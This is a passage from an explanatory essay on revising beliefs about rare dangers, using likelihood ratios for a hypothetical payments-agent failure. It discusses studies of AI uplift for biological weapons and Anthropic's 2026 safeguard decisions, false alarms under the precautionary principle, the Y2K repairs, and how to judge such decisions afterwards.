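| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief that failures can spread | Five-year chance of the payments failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One near miss | 6 | 40% | 4% |
| One quiet year | 0.9 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Five quiet years | 0.59 | 6% | 0.6% |
| A clean test at five banks | 0.11 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A year without incidents is weak evidence against a rare danger, because most years would be quiet even if the danger were real. It would take 17 quiet years to offset the evidence from one near miss. A quiet year is even weaker evidence if the agents handled hardly any payments that year.

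A test is more informative than a quiet year because it is more likely to reveal the danger if it exists. In the five-bank test with faulty data, the analysts expect the agents to make the same mistake 90% of the time if failures can spread and 10% of the time if they can't. A clean result therefore lowers the estimate as much as about 21 quiet years would, bringing it below the 0.5% at which the $50 million fallback pays for itself.

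All these ratios are judgements. A sceptic who thinks coincidences are fairly common might give the near miss a ratio of 2, which raises the five-year figure only to 1.8%. It helps to write the ratios down before the evidence arrives. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating five newspaper reports of one near miss as five near misses.

The near miss is also evidence about the safeguards, because staff stopped the fault in twenty minutes. If the bank therefore lowers the chance that safeguards act too slowly from 20% to 15%, the final figure is 3% instead of 4%. A ban on payments agents is better than the fallback only above 9.5%, so neither figure justifies one.

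### AI and biological weapons, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have had to make revisions like these about a real danger, that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. The early studies were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave experts and students "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Uplift is the improvement over what people can do without the model, usually with only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described the RAND exercise in which a language model made little difference to teams' plans.

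Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that partway through its study, RAND had added a team with a lot of experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. The finding that AI made little difference therefore depended partly on whom RAND had recruited.

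Models then improved quickly. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used its model Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards removed scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic had said it would need stronger safeguards if the ratio between the two scores reached 2.8. The ratio was 2.53, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

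*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, as opposed to planning it. The 153 participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models from the summer of 2025. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

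So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (a reduction in success) to 2.62.

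The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill holds novices back even when a model can supply the knowledge. In that trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

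The trial also produced an unusually good record of people changing their minds. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. After learning the true figure, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

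A small revision was sensible because such an outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or with experts who need no help, and the trial covered neither. The trial may not explain the whole change, since the forecasters had seen one another's answers. They recorded how they would respond to a future result. If a repeat found that AI multiplied success by five, their median would be 0.7%. This record will make it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result.

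### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic kept its safeguards after the trial and later added to them. It uses two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic. It meets the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

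In June, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as meeting the lower threshold but not the higher, and called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It launched the public version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked and diverted to a weaker model. By August it had a more accurate filter, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer diversions. Anthropic made this change without concluding that the danger was smaller.

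Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, also updated the higher threshold, so anyone comparing decisions from before and after August has to check which definition applied. The report also disclosed that bioweapon filters had not run on contractor chats, a lapse that lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if the lapse caused no harm, it is weak evidence that the filters are unnecessary, because contractors are not the main people they are meant to stop. It is much better evidence that a company can mistakenly believe a safeguard is working.

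In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the higher threshold either, but kept the extra restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5. It described the remaining risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible", whereas in February it had said "very low but not negligible". The company apparently judged the risk to be higher than before, but it gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much higher.

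*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that later that month the company said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) adds that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days and could not tell whether anyone intended harm. The users in the company's case studies were working scientists. Legitimate research would look much the same, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1, although some users' attempts to hide their purpose raise it.

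The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version keeps strong biology safeguards and that biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted one. The company again decided that the model had not met the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but asked what result would have met the threshold. He also doubted that the company's method would anticipate a sudden jump in ability.

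### How the trial and the precaution can both be reasonable

The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, but Anthropic had to decide what to do about newer models that anyone might use, including more skilled people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The stakes also matter, because a trial can find no statistically significant effect without ruling out one large enough to justify expensive safeguards. In the earlier invented example, one biological attack succeeded every thousand years without AI. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion, and that AI multiplies the rate of successful attacks by the same factor as it multiplied success on a typical task in the trial. Multiplying the rate by 1.4 adds $400 million a year to the expected loss, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds about $1.6 billion.

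Another reason to act first is that trials and safeguards both take time. A member of the trial team, writing for METR, notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running, and that safeguards take months to develop. The team member recommends building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and running new trials about every six months. The trial that was run cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the losses above.

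Anthropic's position is weaker on what evidence would lead it to relax its safeguards. It kept the stronger safeguards on Opus 4 even though the measured uplift was below its own threshold, and by February it had not repeated the planning trial on its most capable model. Caution is defensible while the evidence is this uncertain, but unless Anthropic says what result would reassure it, it cannot show that such a result would lead it to relax them.

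### How past warnings turned out

It would help to know how often warnings about new dangers prove right. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. It covers 14 hazards that people were warned about early but took no action to prevent. The first credible warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

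In a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88, most of them from a handful of books and other works. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science had shown with high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

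Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms that regulators had acted on: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, scientists had not settled the question, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The rest included alarms that regulators never acted on and cases where avoiding one risk created another.

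Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their review is a good answer to anyone who cites acid rain as a hoax, but it does not establish that conclusion. The 2001 volume covers warnings that people ignored and that came true, while the 88 cases in the review are warnings that critics had already called false. Neither is a fair sample of all warnings, so the four false alarms among the 88 cannot be used to estimate how often warnings in general are false.

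The count of four false alarms also depends on strict rules. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator acted on it, although the claim was a false alarm for parents who believed it. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the total could reach about 33. False alarms can also do harm, as in 1976, when the measures against swine flu caused some deaths.

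According to PreventionWeb's summary, five stories in the 2013 volume show the benefits of responding promptly to a warning.

These cases are an uncertain guide to speculative risks, because most of them concern things people were already using or exposed to. A speculative warning can also fail because the technology never arrives. The people who expected self-replicating nanomachines soon were wrong, but the warning that such machines might consume the world remains untested because nobody has built them. If banks never let agents control payments, the warning about a joint failure will also remain untested.

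A fairer study would list speculative warnings before anyone knew their outcomes, then follow every one. Researchers would still have to decide how to treat warnings that people heeded.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, according to the *Slate* article *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, and very little went wrong. The failures it mentions include a $91,000 late fee for a rented video.

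People who think the repairs worked can point to faults in the code. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, an insurance executive says that the programs his company examined would have failed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* adds that some real failures, including satellites that were out of action for hours, seemed trivial only because people expected an apocalypse. This is strong evidence that the fault existed, but it does not show that repairing everything in advance was cheaper than waiting to see what broke.

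Comparing countries gives more direct evidence on that question. The United States spent about $100 billion and Britain an estimated £20 billion, while Italy, Russia and Paraguay spent far less and seemed to do about as well. An article in The Conversation, which treats the problem as real, notes that people said the same of South Korea.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* replies that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* likewise finds that Russia and the United States reached the same outcome for different reasons. This explanation fits Italy less well, because it was a rich country with plenty of computers. Italy may have benefited from repairs that international suppliers made for all their customers. If so, it could spend little, but its experience doesn't show that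 every country could have done the same.

The economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted, although the work prevented some fairly minor problems. He thinks evidence available early in 1999 already justified "fix on failure", which means repairing programs when they go wrong. He recalls in *Y2K* that the consultancy Gartner had suggested about 30% of failures would happen before 2000, because computers would already be making calculations about later dates. Yet 1999 passed without serious incidents, even in places that had done little to prepare.

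That silence was much more informative than a quiet year for payments agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimist expected an average of ten serious failures in an unprepared country and an optimist expected 0.5. If 30% of failures were due before 2000, the pessimist would have expected three by then and the optimist 0.15. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is 5% on the pessimist's view (*e*<sup>−3</sup>) and 86% on the optimist's (*e*<sup>−0.15</sup>). The silence therefore favours the optimist's view by about 17 to 1.

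A pessimist could answer that programs that use future dates would fail early, while those that only read today's date would not fail until midnight on 31 December. That was a good reason to repair power stations and air traffic control in advance, but a weak reason to do the same for an office system that someone could mend the next morning.

The Y2K warning correctly identified the fault, but the disaster it predicted in unprepared countries did not happen. By 1999 the response was probably larger than it needed to be, though we can't say exactly how much larger because nobody ran the same systems without the repairs.

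Some precautions avoid this problem. The manual payments fallback cannot prevent a joint failure, so if the agents never fail together, the central bank will know that the fallback was not the reason. But a limit on how many payments agents may approve might prevent a joint failure, so if none happened, the bank could not easily tell whether the limit was the reason. To find out, it would need to compare its country with others that set no limit, or keep testing whether a fault can spread.

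### Judging a decision afterwards

A single outcome is a poor test of a decision about a rare event. Suppose one central bank puts the chance of the payments failure at 1% and builds the fallback, while another puts it at 0.2% and does not. Five years without a failure would be almost equally likely under both estimates, so that outcome wouldn't show which was right. A failure would be five times as likely under the first estimate, so it would be evidence against the second, but it would not prove that the second bank reasoned badly. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by scoring many predictions, but a central bank makes few decisions of this kind.

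Judging a decision fairly therefore means asking what the decision-makers knew at the time, as in hypothetical retrospection. Quiggin's criticism of the year 2000 repairs meets this standard because it relies on evidence from early 1999. It does not apply to a manager who began repairs in 1997, before that evidence existed, so the same spending could be prudent in 1997 but wasteful in 1999.

This kind of judgement needs records that predate the outcome. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* lists countries that US State Department inspectors had assessed or planned to assess, including visits to Rome and Moscow. Such assessments let historians compare what officials expected with what happened. For the payments example, the central bank could keep these:

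| Record made at the time | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|
| The estimate, its range and the reasons for it | Whether the figure was defensible |
| The options considered and their costs | Whether the bank overlooked a cheaper one |
| Objections from staff and outsiders | Whether someone had a better argument that the bank ignored |
| Results that would change the decision | Whether the bank acted when they arrived |
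| Tests the bank considered but did not run | Whether it could easily have known more |

The last row stops people from using ignorance as an excuse. If the central bank could have tested for shared faults for $500,000 and chose not to, it cannot defend itself after a failure by saying that nobody knew whether faults could spread.
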